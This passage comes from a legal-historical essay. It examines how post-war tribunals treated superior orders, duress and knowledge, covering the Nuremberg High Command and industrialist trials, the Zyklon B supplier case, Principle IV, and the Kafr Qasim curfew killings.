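The High Command case, which ended in October 1948, involved thirteen senior German officers. They had received orders from Hitler and Keitel and passed many of them on. One objection was that Law No. 10 had created new crimes after the fact. The judges answered, in a passage reproduced by PHDN, that the law had only "declared, developed, and implemented" existing international law.

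The judges were cautious about convicting a commander merely for passing on an order. Garraway quotes their view that international law does not hold field commanders responsible for issuing orders that are "not obviously criminal," unless the prosecution shows that they knew the orders were criminal. The judges did not expect commanders to examine every legal detail of orders from headquarters. But fear of punishment did not excuse a general who passed on an obviously criminal order, such as the one to execute captured Soviet political officers, unless he was in such immediate physical danger that he could no longer choose between right and wrong.

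But the same judges acquitted all the officers of the charge of aggressive war, as the contents of the official *Law Reports Vol 12* confirm. The prosecution had argued that they committed a crime by preparing and fighting Germany's wars of conquest. To be guilty, a person had to know that his country intended an aggressive war, be in a position to shape or influence the policy behind it, and use that position to further the policy. High rank was not enough, so a field marshal who carried out plans that others had decided on was not guilty of this crime, though he remained responsible for any atrocities he ordered during the fighting.

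This policy-level rule comes close to Oppenheim's idea that only the superior should be held responsible. The judges called soldiers and officers below the policy level the policy makers' "instrument," and thought that using so many people this way made the policy makers' crime worse. But under this rule, a soldier who fights in an illegal war does not need an excuse, because the definition of the crime does not include fighting in it. In July 1945, Jackson had wanted much the same protection for the private soldier.

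One reason obedience may matter much more for the war as a whole than for the killings within it is that a soldier can see that he is shooting a prisoner, but usually knows little about the diplomacy that makes a war lawful or unlawful. Another is that without some limit, a defeated country's entire army would be liable. Some members of the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, raised this worry in 1950. The Commission's *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles* records the understanding that only high-ranking officers and high state officials can be guilty of "waging" aggressive war.

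### Principle IV

The United Nations General Assembly affirmed the principles of the Nuremberg charter and judgment in December 1946 but did not spell them out. In 1947 it gave that job to the International Law Commission, which adopted the principles in 1950. Under Principle IV, a person who acted on the order of his government or a superior remains responsible under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him."

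The commission had thus made the judges' remark part of the rule, as a condition of liability. It also left out the second half of Article 8, on mitigation, because it considered punishment a matter for the court trying the case. Under Article 8, an order could reduce the punishment but never lead to an acquittal, whereas Principle IV implies that a person with no moral choice should be acquitted.

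The commission's commentary quotes the Nuremberg passage and repeats that orders are no defense if a moral choice was possible, but it does not explain what a moral choice is. Lawyers have since understood the phrase in more than one way.

On a narrow reading, a person lacks a moral choice only under duress. The Einsatzgruppen and High Command judgments fit this reading well, since the judges in both looked for an immediate threat. It also fits a trial of German industrialists, in which the judges quoted the moral choice passage while considering whether pressure from the Nazi state amounted to necessity, as the trial record from the Mazal Library shows. The words "in fact possible" also suggest that the question is whether the person could have refused, not whether refusing would have been unpleasant. But on this reading Principle IV adds little, because duress is a defense whether or not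 the threat comes with an order.

A wider reading of Principle IV would also cover people who did not realize that anything was wrong. A soldier who reasonably believes that his order is lawful sees no moral choice to make, so the Hostages judges' exception could come under the principle. This reading resembles what Takemura calls the *mens rea* (mental element) principle, which is associated with Yoram Dinstein. On this view, obedience is no defense in itself, but it is one of the facts that may show the accused acted under compulsion or by mistake and so lacked the mental element. But ignorance is not obviously a lack of choice, since a soldier who misunderstands the law can still refuse to fire.

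The trials give almost no support to a broader reading of "moral choice" in which military training, propaganda or fear for one's career could remove it, though the phrase itself does not clearly rule this out. Many of the defendants, including Keitel, could have made such a claim, and the judges in the High Command case explicitly rejected fear of a disadvantage that was not immediate as a defense.

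The narrow reading therefore seems closest to how judges ruled in the 1940s, at least where the accused knew that the order was criminal. It does not explain the Hostages judgment, which depended on knowledge. The War Crimes Commission had failed to choose between knowledge and compulsion in 1945, and Principle IV combined them in a phrase vague enough to support either.

The legal force of Principle IV was also uncertain. The International Law Commission had decided that its task was to formulate the Nuremberg principles, not to judge whether they were already international law. Manley Hudson, its American member, abstained from the vote on this part of the report, partly because he thought the status of the text was still in doubt. The commission then sent the principles to the General Assembly without a recommendation, according to its own later summary.

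Governments did not adopt the moral choice test. Garraway writes that it "proved unacceptable," and they had trouble agreeing on an alternative. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a rule on superior orders at the 1949 conference that produced the Geneva Conventions, but delegates rejected it. One objected that the conference was "not here to work out international penal law." In 1977 a majority of governments supported a rule based on whether the subordinate knew or should have known that he was committing a grave breach of those conventions, but it fell short of the required two-thirds. When governments agreed on Article 33 of the Rome Statute in 1998, they again relied on knowledge and manifest illegality, and left compulsion to the separate defense of duress.

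## The Zyklon B trial of a commercial supplier's staff, 1946

From 1 to 8 March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three civilians from a pest-control firm. The prosecution accused them of selling a legal product, the insecticide Zyklon B, to a customer they knew was using it for murder. It did not allege that any of them had killed anyone himself. The main trial at Nuremberg was still under way, so the court had no Nuremberg judgment or moral choice test to guide it.

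The firm, Tesch and Stabenow, had the sole right to sell Zyklon B east of the river Elbe. The manufacturers shipped the gas directly to the firm's customers. Much of the firm's work had been fumigating ships in Hamburg. Healey's dissertation *Nazi Crimes, British Justice* (2017), based on the trial files, describes how the war changed the business. German law let only trained professionals use Zyklon B, but the SS exempted itself and began to do its own gassing. The firm then did less fumigation for the SS and instead sold it gas and trained its men.

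Bruno Tesch, a chemist, owned the firm. His deputy, Karl Weinbacher, had legal authority to act for it and ran it for about 200 days a year while Tesch traveled. Joachim Drosihn, a zoologist, was the senior gassing technician and also traveled for about half the year.

The case began in the late summer of 1945, when a former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, wrote to the British authorities. Investigators arrested twenty employees. They recommended charging Tesch with advising the German army on gassing people, supplying the gas and training the SS to kill with it; Weinbacher only with supplying it; and Drosihn with staying in his job although he knew what the gas was for. The British army's lawyers instead charged all three with supplying the gas "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used," and dropped the training charge. One of the lawyers advised a joint trial, partly because Weinbacher and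 Drosihn would make better witnesses for Tesch if they were not defendants.

### The evidence of knowledge

Three army officers decided the case, with advice from a lawyer called the judge advocate. According to the official law report in Legal Tools' *The Zyklon B Case*, he told them they had to be sure that someone had killed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the gas had come from Tesch and Stabenow, and that the accused had known it was for killing people.

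The first two facts were easier to prove. An SS man and a prisoner doctor described the gassings at Auschwitz, and the firm's accounts recorded deliveries to the camp. Tesch's lawyer suggested that the SS might have got the gas it used for killing from someone else. The prosecutor replied that the firm had a monopoly in the area.

The evidence of knowledge was more disputed. Sehm testified that in the autumn of 1942 he had found one of Tesch's travel reports in the firm's files. He said it described a meeting at which senior army officers told Tesch that burying the growing number of Jews they shot was unhygienic, and that they proposed to kill them with prussic acid instead. According to Sehm, Tesch suggested releasing the gas in a closed room, as he did for vermin, and offered to train SS men in the method. Sehm said he made a note of this but burned it the next day on a friend's advice.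 The friend and his wife partly confirmed his story, but they had discussed the events between his testimony and theirs.

Investigators never found the report. Healey thinks Tesch or an air raid may have destroyed it. Two other employees gave evidence that only partly supported Sehm. Erna Biagini, who ran the file room, remembered a travel report stating that Zyklon B could kill people as well as vermin, but nothing in it about a meeting with the army. Anna Uenzelmann, a stenographer, said Tesch had told her in about June 1942 that the gas was being used on people, and that he seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of it. His lawyer argued that such a careful man would hardly have put a state secret in a report that anyone in the office could read.

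The three accounts conflict over whether Tesch proposed the killing or merely heard about it. A medical orderly who had taken one of Tesch's courses testified that Tesch had not taught him how to gas prisoners. But the charge required only that Tesch knew about the killing and kept supplying the gas, and the three employees agreed on that. Healey adds that Biagini and Uenzelmann were unlikely to face charges and had little reason to lie.

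The prosecution also relied on the quantities sold. Tesch, in *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, swore that he had known nothing of the "huge deliveries" to Auschwitz. A table signed by his head bookkeeper shows sales to the camp of about 7,500 kilograms in 1942 and 12,200 in 1943. Sachsenhausen, the next largest buyer among the camps in 1942, took about 1,400 and 2,900 kilograms in the same years. Gustav Koch, one of the firm's technicians, told investigators he was astonished by the sales figures because "there cannot be that quantity of vermin."

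The sales figures are weaker evidence of the defendants' knowledge than they look. Sales to Sachsenhausen grew faster than sales to Auschwitz, so growth alone did not indicate mass murder. Weinbacher's lawyer also argued that killing people took far less gas than killing insects, so the amount used for murder would not have stood out in the accounts. If he was right, most of the gas was used for delousing even at Auschwitz, and a salesman could have seen the totals without suspecting that any of it was used to kill people.

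The judge advocate thought the prosecution's best argument against Tesch was the inference that such a man "must have known every little thing about his business." The prosecution had no direct evidence of knowledge against Weinbacher and relied on "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm itself." Weinbacher ran the firm for most of the year, could read the travel reports and earned a commission on profits. He said he had read only some of the reports and had never seen total sales for any one customer.

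### Two death sentences and an acquittal

After deliberating for an hour and three-quarters, the court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher and acquitted Drosihn. The British hanged the two men on 16 May 1946. Courts of this kind did not give reasons, and the closest thing to an explanation is a memo in which a senior army lawyer recommended confirming the verdicts. Healey reports that the lawyer found four kinds of evidence conclusive: testimony from camp staff, the sales accounts, testimony from the firm's employees, and letters showing that the SS had helped the firm find new offices after an air raid. None of this evidence concerned Weinbacher in particular. He seems to have been hanged largely because of his position, from which the court inferred what he knew.

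The judge advocate stressed that Drosihn was a subordinate and asked whether any evidence showed that he could have influenced or prevented the transfer of gas to Auschwitz. If he could not, the judge advocate said, he was not guilty whatever he knew. Drosihn had no part in sales, and when both of his superiors were away, the head bookkeeper had authority to act for the firm.

Healey thinks the officers probably acquitted Drosihn because of his subordinate position, and Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Rathausausstellung 2017* (2017), an exhibition on the British military trials in Hamburg's Curiohaus building, similarly attributes the acquittal to his lack of influence on the firm's business. But the officers may have had another reason, so the acquittal doesn't establish a rule that employees without power over a sale are never responsible for it. Drosihn denied knowing about the gassings, and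 no witness linked him to the travel report. He was also more candid than Tesch about the camps, testifying that he had seen things there that were contrary to human dignity and had told Tesch so.

The judge advocate's advice also doesn't explain why the power to stop a crime should matter, since an accessory does not usually need it. The crewman who fetches ammunition for the shooting at the lifeboat has helped, even if a shipmate would have fetched it instead. The advice makes more sense if it concerned what Drosihn had contributed. The charge was supplying gas, and a technician who inspected delousing chambers had not supplied any. On this reading, a clerk who knowingly processed the Auschwitz orders might be guilty even though she could not have canceled them. If the advice instead protects anyone who could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries, she would be acquitted.

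The prosecutors' choices fit the broader reading somewhat better. By their own accounts, Sehm, Biagini and Uenzelmann had learned in 1942 that the gas could be or was being used on people, but the British called them as witnesses and charged none of them. Weinbacher's lawyer objected that his client was only an employee too. Prosecutors often spare minor figures whose testimony they need, however, so this is weak evidence about the law. Their decision not to use the investigators' charge against Drosihn is stronger evidence, because that charge would have made it a crime simply to stay at the firm while knowing of the killings.

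### Orders and fear of the SS

None of the three men pleaded superior orders. Tesch had come close in September 1945, when he told investigators that he had to follow the orders of the government and the army high command in any case. At the trial he said instead that he had known nothing of the crime, which made it hard to argue that he had been ordered to assist in it. Weinbacher and Drosihn did argue that, as Tesch's subordinates, they were not responsible for the firm's decisions.

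The defense lawyers raised pressure from the SS only after the convictions, when they asked for lighter sentences. Tesch's lawyer said that if his client had known and consented, he had done so under enormous pressure, and that the SS would have found another way without him. Weinbacher's lawyer said that an employee might have thought the use of the gas was Tesch's responsibility, and that the SS would have handed Weinbacher to the Gestapo if he had refused to supply it. The court took 15 minutes to sentence both men to death.

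The court gave no reasons for the sentences either, so nobody can tell whether it disbelieved these claims or thought them too slight to matter. The law report mentions no evidence that anyone threatened either man. According to Healey, Weinbacher had also undermined his plea by arguing earlier that he would have quit if he had known about the killings, which suggests that he thought he could leave safely. The case shows that a court was unmoved by vague claims of pressure in mitigation, but leaves open how a British court would have treated a supplier who proved that the SS had threatened his life.

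### The directors and the manager of Degesch

Tesch's firm sold Zyklon B under an agreement with Degesch, the company that controlled sales of the gas. The chemical company IG Farben owned 42.5 percent of Degesch, and three of the Farben directors whom an American tribunal tried at Nuremberg sat on Degesch's 11-member board, according to Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII, Page 1168*. One of them, Wilhelm Mann, chaired the board.

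The tribunal accepted that Degesch had supplied large quantities of gas that the SS used for mass murder, but in 1948 it acquitted the three directors of this part of the charges. The board had rarely met and had received uninformative reports, and the judges found that its members had no real influence on how Degesch was run and no significant knowledge of how customers used its products. They also held that large shipments to concentration camps did not prove knowledge of murder, because crowded camps with poor sanitation plainly needed insecticide (Mazal Library, *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII, Page 1169*).

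This is close to the argument the defense made in Hamburg. The two outcomes are easy to reconcile for Tesch, who managed his own firm closely and whose employees testified to what he had written or told them. They are harder to reconcile for Weinbacher, because his control over daily business, though far greater than Mann's, did not prove that he knew how the gas was being used. The American judges would probably have wanted more evidence than the atmosphere of the firm before convicting him.

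Gerhard Peters, who managed Degesch, had both control and knowledge. He testified at Nuremberg that in the summer of 1943 an SS officer, Kurt Gerstein, had sworn him to secrecy on pain of death and told him about the extermination program. Peters did not describe any threat for refusing to deliver the gas. He went on supplying it, and German prosecutors charged him with helping to kill at least 300,000 people.

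A Frankfurt court sentenced Peters to five years in prison in 1949 for contributing to manslaughter. It acquitted two other Degesch employees, Hans Ulrich Kaufmann and Karl Amend, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) reported in *Two Germans Charged with Giving Nazis Poison Gas to Exterminate Jews*. On appeal, a higher court ruled that the crime was murder. After further appeals and retrials, a court in Wiesbaden imposed six years, according to JTA's *German Faces Trial for Supplying Gas to Nazi Extermination Camp*. Although that sentence was final, Peters then won a new trial by offering evidence that Gerstein had been troubled by his conscience. Hébert (1999), in *Kurt Gerstein's Actions and Intentions in Light of Three Post-War Legal Proceedings*, describes Gerstein as a devout Protestant who had joined the SS to work against the regime from inside.

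In May 1955 the Frankfurt court acquitted Peters, who had told it that he had only wanted "to make possible a more humane method of killing." The judge did not believe that Peters had thought the killings legal. But he found no conclusive proof that the SS had used Peters's shipments in the gas chambers, since Gerstein might have diverted them to harmless uses. Peters could then have been guilty at most of assisting a failed attempt, which German courts could no longer punish after the law changed in 1953. JTA's *Supplier of Cyanide Used in Killing Jews at Auschwitz Acquitted* (1955) notes that Gerstein did not claim in his confession to have diverted any of the regular shipments. A former prisoner also testified that guards had taken Degesch cans to the gas chambers.

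The result is hard to defend morally, because Peters had admitted much more than anyone proved against Weinbacher. The legal outcome depended on whether the supplier's gas could be linked to the deaths. The Hamburg court had inferred that link from a monopoly and a set of accounts, while the Frankfurt court wanted proof about particular shipments.

### Selling something with lawful uses

Tesch's lawyer also argued that, even if Tesch knew something about the killings, supplying a product could be a war crime only if the product was by its nature meant for killing people. Zyklon B had lawful uses, and selling it was legal in Germany. The convictions imply that the court rejected this argument. The law report treats the case as authority that the laws of war bind "anybody who is in a position to assist in their violation," including civilians making ordinary commercial sales.

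The lawful uses still mattered as evidence, because someone who supplies insecticide to a crowded camp can plausibly claim ignorance, which a supplier of gas chambers could hardly do. The prosecution therefore had to prove what the accused knew about this customer, and in Weinbacher's case it did so only by inference.

Later courts have relied on the case more than seems justified, given that the court gave no reasons for its verdict. Healey notes that American judges hearing human rights suits against companies have often cited Tesch's training courses for the SS, although the British had dropped that charge. In a suit against the oil company Talisman, a federal court used the gas to illustrate when help counts as substantial. The court reasoned that the killings would not have happened in the same way without the gas, and that help can be substantial even if the criminals could have managed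 by other means. This answers Tesch's lawyer, who had argued that the SS would have found another way.

Vietnamese plaintiffs also relied on the case when they sued Dow Chemical and other makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces had sprayed during the Vietnam War. In 2005 the judge drew on the Zyklon B trial to reject the companies' defense that they had made the herbicide under government contract. But he dismissed the suit because he found that spraying herbicides had not violated international law at the time, so the companies had not assisted a violation.

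## How Flick, IG Farben and Krupp pleaded necessity, 1947 to 1948

Most of the German industrialists whom American judges tried at Nuremberg in 1947 and 1948 for using forced labor pleaded necessity, arguing that the Nazi state had left them no choice. They could hardly claim ignorance, because the laborers worked in their own plants, whereas Tesch and the Degesch directors could claim that they did not know what the SS did with their gas.

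The plea had some basis in fact. The army was drafting German workers while the government set production quotas that companies could not meet without replacements. Employers had to apply to state labor offices, which sent them foreign civilians, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates. Under government decrees, employers who broke the labor rules faced imprisonment in a concentration camp or even death, and the authorities treated any obstruction of war production as sabotage.

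The laws of war let a country make prisoners of war work, though not in war operations. Zuppi points out in *Slave Labor in Nuremberg's I.G. Farben Case* that the United States also used captured Germans as laborers. But Germany had deported at least five million people from occupied countries to work for its war effort, and the judges had no doubt that this was a crime. They had to decide which employers could be excused for taking part.

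### Flick and the extra freight cars

Friedrich Flick and five senior associates stood trial first, from April to December 1947. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), Flick controlled a dozen coal, steel and engineering companies with at least 120,000 workers and ran them from a Berlin office of about 100 people.

Law No. 10 ruled out orders as a defense. In answer to the necessity plea, the prosecutors argued that the defendants could not use orders even in mitigation, because they were neither soldiers nor officials and had received no orders in the military sense. To plead duress, the prosecutors said, the defendants had to show a "clear and present danger." But the prosecutors conceded that the defendants had good reason to fear drastic action against anyone who refused forced workers.

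The judges thought this danger was clear and present for anyone living in Nazi Germany, where the secret police could act at once against a person who obstructed a decree. They did not read Law No. 10 as abolishing the necessity defense, and said a court that did might be accused of "wreaking vengeance rather than administering justice." Their test, taken from an American treatise on criminal law, required that the accused had acted to avoid an evil "both serious and irreparable," had no other adequate means of escape, and used a remedy that was not out of proportion to the evil.

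On this basis the judges excused four of the six men: Otto Steinbrinck, Odilo Burkart, Konrad Kaletsch and Hermann Terberger. None of the four had taken active steps to obtain forced workers. The army and the SS ran the prisoners' camps, and plant managers could enter them only with permission. At the Groeditz plant, the SS took away sick inmates to kill them, although the manager tried to prevent it.

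The judges rejected the necessity defense for Flick and his nephew Bernhard Weiss because of one transaction. With Flick's knowledge and approval, Weiss had sought a larger production quota for a plant that built railway freight cars, and had then helped obtain Russian prisoners of war to build them. The judges found that the plant's management had initiated the plan to keep the plant running near capacity. They added in Weiss's favor that the state expected every manager to use his facilities fully.

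The distinction makes sense if a threat excuses only the acts it caused. Nobody had threatened to punish Weiss for failing to ask for a bigger order, so fear could not explain why he asked. The distinction also excuses a good deal. A manager who reported that he was short of workers, knowing that the labor office would send deportees, kept the necessity defense because the judges accepted that this was the only way to get workers.

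The judges convicted three of the six men. Flick received seven years for using forced labor, keeping a French steel plant from its owners and giving money to the SS. Steinbrinck received five years for belonging to the SS and helping to finance it. Weiss received two and a half years for forced labor alone, and the judges acquitted the other three men, according to the trial record from the Mazal Library.

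The judges also cleared Weiss, Burkart and Kaletsch over the French plant, at Rombach in Lorraine, for a reason unrelated to threats. The United Nations War Crimes Commission quotes the judges as calling the three "Flick's salaried employees without capital interest in his enterprises." They had given Flick information and advice, but he made the decisions and he alone stood to gain or lose. Similar reasoning may have saved Joachim Drosihn in the Zyklon B trial. It did not give employees general immunity, because Weiss was also an employee when he sought the Russian prisoners.

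### IG Farben and the plant at Auschwitz

The second trial involved 23 managers of IG Farben, which employed nearly 188,000 people by 1942. In July 1948, the judges convicted 13 of them and acquitted 10 (US Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, *The IG Farben Trial*, 1948). The sentences ran from 18 months to eight years. Most of the convictions were for plundering factories in occupied countries, and only five men were found guilty over forced labor.

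The IG Farben judges accepted much the same account of Nazi terror as the Flick tribunal. They thought the government would have treated an executive's open refusal as treasonous sabotage, and they cited credible evidence that Hitler would have welcomed the chance to make an example of a Farben leader. They then relied on the main Nuremberg judgment's remark about moral choice, but went further than that judgment had. They wrote that an order alone was no justification, but that it was "a complete defense" if the circumstances left the person no moral choice except to comply.

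The Farben judges also turned the Flick ruling into a general test. A defendant could not plead necessity if he was himself responsible for the order or for carrying it out, if he did more than it required, or if he had acted on "his own initiative." They found support in a French trial of the steelmaker Hermann Roechling, who had suggested drafting young Belgians for forced labor. The French judges had acquitted two of his colleagues after finding no proof that they showed initiative.

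Farben's construction at Auschwitz failed this test. In 1940 the economics ministry told the company to choose a site in Silesia for a new synthetic rubber plant. Otto Ambros, the company's rubber expert, recommended Auschwitz. The site had coal and water, was out of reach of air attacks from the west, and was near a concentration camp that could supply labor. The judges found that the camp was an important factor in the choice, though they were not convinced it was the decisive one. They also found that the company had planned to use prisoners from the beginning.

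IG Farben had asked for the prisoners; the SS had not forced the company to take them. Rudolf Hoess, the commandant of Auschwitz, preferred to keep them working inside the camp. Farben later paid for a separate camp at Monowitz, across the road from the site, to house them. Food and clothing were inadequate at both camps, and the SS sent many prisoners who became too weak to work to the gas chambers at Birkenau. The judges accepted that the company had not wanted this treatment and had supplied extra soup at noon, but held that its managers knew of the abuse and had made the prisoners' misery worse.

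Ambros and Walter Duerrfeld, the chief engineer on the site, each received eight years, and Heinrich Buetefisch, the fuel expert, received six. Fritz ter Meer, Ambros's superior, received seven years for forced labor and plunder together. Under the initiative test, the engineer who ran a project could therefore be punished more severely than the executive above him. Duerrfeld was not on the company's managing board, and most of the men who were on it were acquitted of the forced labor charge.

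The fifth man was Carl Krauch, who distributed labor within the chemical industry for the government. In a January 1944 letter to another official, he had defended "the initiative displayed by my staff in the procurement of labor." The tribunal sentenced him to six years in prison.

Eight other managers ran large Farben plants and sat on the company's technical committee. They knew that their plants used forced workers, and the committee had approved money for barracks to house 160,000 foreigners. The judges excused all eight, reasoning that government inspectors supervised the plants closely and that the managers had only accepted the workers whom the state assigned. The judges also found no proof that the committee knew how actively Ambros and the others had sought prisoners at Auschwitz.

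The Gestapo had decided to hang five Russians in public at a camp attached to the Bitterfeld plant, to frighten the other workers. The judges noted in the plant leader's favor that the management protested and, "at no little risk," withheld its cooperation. They mentioned no punishment for this. The risk supports the plea of necessity, but the episode also suggests that managers had some room between obeying an order fully and openly defying the regime. It does not prove that a manager could safely have turned away forced workers altogether.

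### Krupp and the defendants' own wishes

Twelve men were tried in the Krupp case, including Alfried Krupp, the owner of the steel and arms company. According to *United States v Krupp* (1948), the judges convicted eleven of them of employing prisoners of war, foreign civilians and camp inmates under inhuman conditions. They sentenced Krupp to 12 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit all his property. The other ten received sentences of between nearly three and 12 years.

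The Krupp defendants made almost the same argument as those in the Flick and IG Farben cases. According to the record from the Mazal Library, they said that not enough other workers were available and that the authorities would have punished them severely for refusing. In the passage reproduced in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal Volume IX*, the judges noted that the Flick tribunal had allowed the defense only in part, and quoted its finding against Flick and Weiss. They did not say that the Flick tribunal had been wrong.

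But the Krupp judges counted compulsion only if it acted on the will of the accused and made him do something he would not otherwise have done. ICRC's *Alfried Krupp et al* reprints their judgment on plunder and forced labor. They found that even if the regime was as oppressive as the defendants claimed, it had not overcome their will, because the company had been eager to use forced labor and the defendants wanted the same thing as the state.

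The judges also held that even if Alfried Krupp would have lost control of his plant and the company's officials their jobs by resisting, the defendants were not justified in protecting themselves at the expense of workers who had no choice. They considered the harm to the workers out of proportion to the losses the defendants avoided. This is the clearest statement in the three judgments that the prospect of losing a job or a business does not excuse a serious crime.

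The Krupp judges also doubted that a heavier threat would have excused the defendants. In a passage reproduced by the Mazal Library, they wrote that the defendants would have been no worse off in a concentration camp than the thousands of people they exposed every day to starvation and air raids on the arms plants. They added that the victims greatly outnumbered the defendants, who were prominent men and "far from lacking influential friends."

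### Where the three tests conflict

All three tribunals would probably have convicted a manager who asked for prisoners when he could have met his quota without them. They would have disagreed about a manager who needed 200 workers to meet his quota, applied for them knowing they would be deportees, and was pleased to get them. The Farben judges would have excused him because he did only what the state required, while the Krupp judges would have convicted him because he would have done the same without the threat.

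The Krupp approach resembles the Einsatzgruppen judges' rule about defendants who agreed with their orders, and it has the same weakness when the threat is real. The initiative test also has the advantage that a court can more easily establish that a manager sent a letter asking for prisoners than establish what he wanted.

The tribunals also differed over proportion. The Flick judges quoted the rule that the remedy must not be out of proportion to the evil, but when they discussed the plea they did not compare the defendants' risk with the harm to the workers. They may have thought the comparison less pressing because they found that Flick's plants had generally treated the workers humanely. The Krupp judges did compare the two and found that the harm to the workers far outweighed the risk to the accused. Under their approach, the necessity defense would rarely succeed where a few managers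 protect themselves by harming many people.

Finally, the judges relied on different kinds of evidence. The Flick and Farben tribunals inferred danger to the defendants largely from the general terror in Germany, while the Krupp tribunal asked whether that terror had driven these particular men to act as they did. The tribunals did not bind one another, and no higher court settled the difference.

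### Judge Hebert's dissent

Paul Hebert, one of the Farben judges and the dean of Louisiana State University's law school, thought his two colleagues had excused far too much. He agreed with the five convictions over forced labor, but in a dissent filed in December 1948, he named 15 other members of the company's managing board whom he would also have convicted, as the Mazal Library records.

Hebert's legal objection was that under Law No. 10 a government order could justify a lighter sentence but was never a full defense. He argued that if compulsory regulations backed by terror could excuse the people who carried them out, a dictatorship could license any crime by decree, and in the end only Hitler would be responsible. He also thought it strange to give businessmen a defense that the main Nuremberg tribunal had denied to officers under strict military discipline.

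This objection is not conclusive. Law No. 10 dealt with orders, and the Flick judges had reasonably replied that a threat is different from an order. Even the judges who convicted the Einsatzgruppen leaders accepted that a real threat to life could excuse a defendant.

Hebert's reading of the facts is more persuasive. He found no credible evidence that any of the defendants had opposed the use of forced labor. The company had largely set its own production quotas, because Krauch and its other planners helped run the war economy. One defendant explained that Farben had not objected because "we simply did not have enough workers any longer." Hebert wrote that the defendants' preference for German workers was irrelevant. He thought people with their technical knowledge could have avoided much of the program without the authorities noticing. He dismissed the idea that Hitler was waiting to punish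 a Farben leader as "pure speculation."

He also questioned the line his colleagues had drawn around Auschwitz. The government had wanted the Auschwitz plant for the war just as it wanted production elsewhere, and he could not see why managers had been free in one place and compelled in the others. He would have held the whole board responsible for Auschwitz even if necessity was a valid defense. A project of that size needed the board's approval, and Krauch had stated before the trial that its members knew about the use of camp inmates and did not protest. (The majority was not satisfied that the board had known this when it approved the plant.)

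Hebert thought that a company officer was guilty only if he had ordered, authorized or otherwise taken part in the crime, but that knowingly approving a criminal policy was enough. He compared the case to one from 1904, in which a Colorado court upheld the conviction of an assistant superintendent at a cotton mill that employed a child under the legal age. Nobody had shown that the superintendent hired the child himself, but he had the power to prevent the child's employment and knew or should have known about it.

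According to the Mazal Library, Hebert wrote that the degree of guilt varied with each man's role, but he found it "untenable" that the chairman of the board should bear none. He agreed with acquitting the three defendants who were neither on the board nor involved in procuring forced labor. His dissent would therefore have extended liability to the whole board, including its chairman, for approving the policy, but it offers little basis for convicting ordinary staff who merely knew about it.

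### Followers in an aggressive war

The industrialists did much better on the charge of aggressive war. The prosecutors had not brought it against Flick, and the Krupp judges dismissed it before the defense presented its case. In the Farben case, the US Military Tribunal Nuremberg acquitted all 23 defendants of the charge. The judges applied the principle that only people at the policy level can commit this crime, and wrote that the defendants' participation "was that of followers and not leaders."

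The judges thought a lower standard would leave no sensible limit on who could be convicted, because most Germans had supported the war in some way. They also thought it unfair to make a private citizen decide during a war whether his own government was the aggressor. A wrong guess could make him a criminal or a traitor. Statesmen and scholars, who knew far more than he would, had not agreed on a definition of aggression.

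This argument is strong for a worker or a junior chemist, but weaker for the heads of a company that had helped to rebuild German industry for war. Hebert agreed to the acquittals with evident reluctance. He called Farben's record "ugly" and said that other judges might reasonably have convicted, especially if some defendants had not ordered important company files destroyed. For the years before the war, he agreed to acquit because the prosecution had not proved that the managers knew Hitler had decided to start a war, though they certainly knew that they were preparing for a possible one.

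Hebert accepted that from the invasion of Poland onward the IG Farben defendants knew or should have known that the war was aggressive. He acquitted them of waging it largely because the main tribunal had acquitted Albert Speer, the armaments minister, of the same charge. He noted that Speer's acquittal was hard to reconcile with the conviction of Admiral Karl Doenitz, because military discipline had left Doenitz with less choice than Speer, a civilian whose work may have mattered more to the war.

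A Farben manager's position protected him from guilt for waging aggressive war if he followed government policy, however much he contributed to the war or knew about the government's plans. He could still be guilty of using forced labor if he sought out prisoners as workers.

### Clemency and the charge of leniency

None of the men given long sentences served them in full. Flick left prison in 1950. On 31 January 1951 John McCloy, the US High Commissioner for Germany, reduced Alfried Krupp's sentence to the time he had already served, freed the Krupp managers still in prison, and returned the fortune the judges had confiscated. McCloy objected that no other Nuremberg defendant had lost his property in this way. His decision changed the punishment but left the verdicts in place, so it does not weaken the Krupp tribunal's reasoning about jobs and property.

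Critics have long argued that the judges were too lenient with businessmen. *The Corporation on Trial*, a TU Freiberg exhibition on IG Farben, describes the outcome of that case as worse than the prosecutors' worst fears. Zuppi calls Hebert's dissent a "lonely voice." In the Zyklon B trial, by contrast, a British court hanged Karl Weinbacher on thin evidence of what he knew, while the IG Farben managers who chose to build at Auschwitz, and whose workers lived "under the shadow of extermination," received at most eight years.

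Defenders of the tribunals can reply that the judges were applying new law and gave the accused the benefit of reasonable doubt, as criminal courts should. The Flick judges also rejected the claim that international law did not bind private businessmen, which a tribunal that wanted to protect them could easily have accepted. The Farben judges did not ignore the documents that showed initiative.

Some historians attribute the leniency to the Cold War, when the United States came to want a strong West German economy. This explains McCloy's decision better than it explains the verdicts, because the Krupp and Farben tribunals ruled in the same summer and reached very different results. Differences between the judges probably mattered more. The Farben majority found that the terror in Germany sufficiently explained what most of the managers did, while Hebert concluded from the same evidence that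 they had cooperated because they needed the workers.

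## How national courts defined a manifestly unlawful order, 1958 to 2001

The Allies judged a defeated enemy at Nuremberg and Hamburg, but in later decades national courts had to judge their own countries' soldiers, whose governments had trained them to obey and wanted them to keep obeying. Most of these courts used some form of the conditional liability approach, so their verdicts often depended on what made an order manifestly unlawful. Judges in Israel, the United States and Germany defined the term somewhat differently.

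### Kafr Qasim and the black flag

In October 1956, hours before Israel attacked Egypt in the Sinai War, the Israeli army moved the start of the curfew in a group of Arab villages near the Jordanian border from the usual 9 p.m. to 5 p.m. The villagers were Israeli citizens living under military rule. Some of them would still be on their way home at 5 p.m., unaware of the change. Major Shmuel Melinki, whose Border Police battalion had to enforce the curfew, testified that he had asked his superior, Colonel Shadmi, what to do about them. As Bilsky recounts in *Kufr Qassem*, Shadmi answered, "I don't want any sentiment, I don't want any arrests," and added an Arabic phrase meaning "God have mercy on them."

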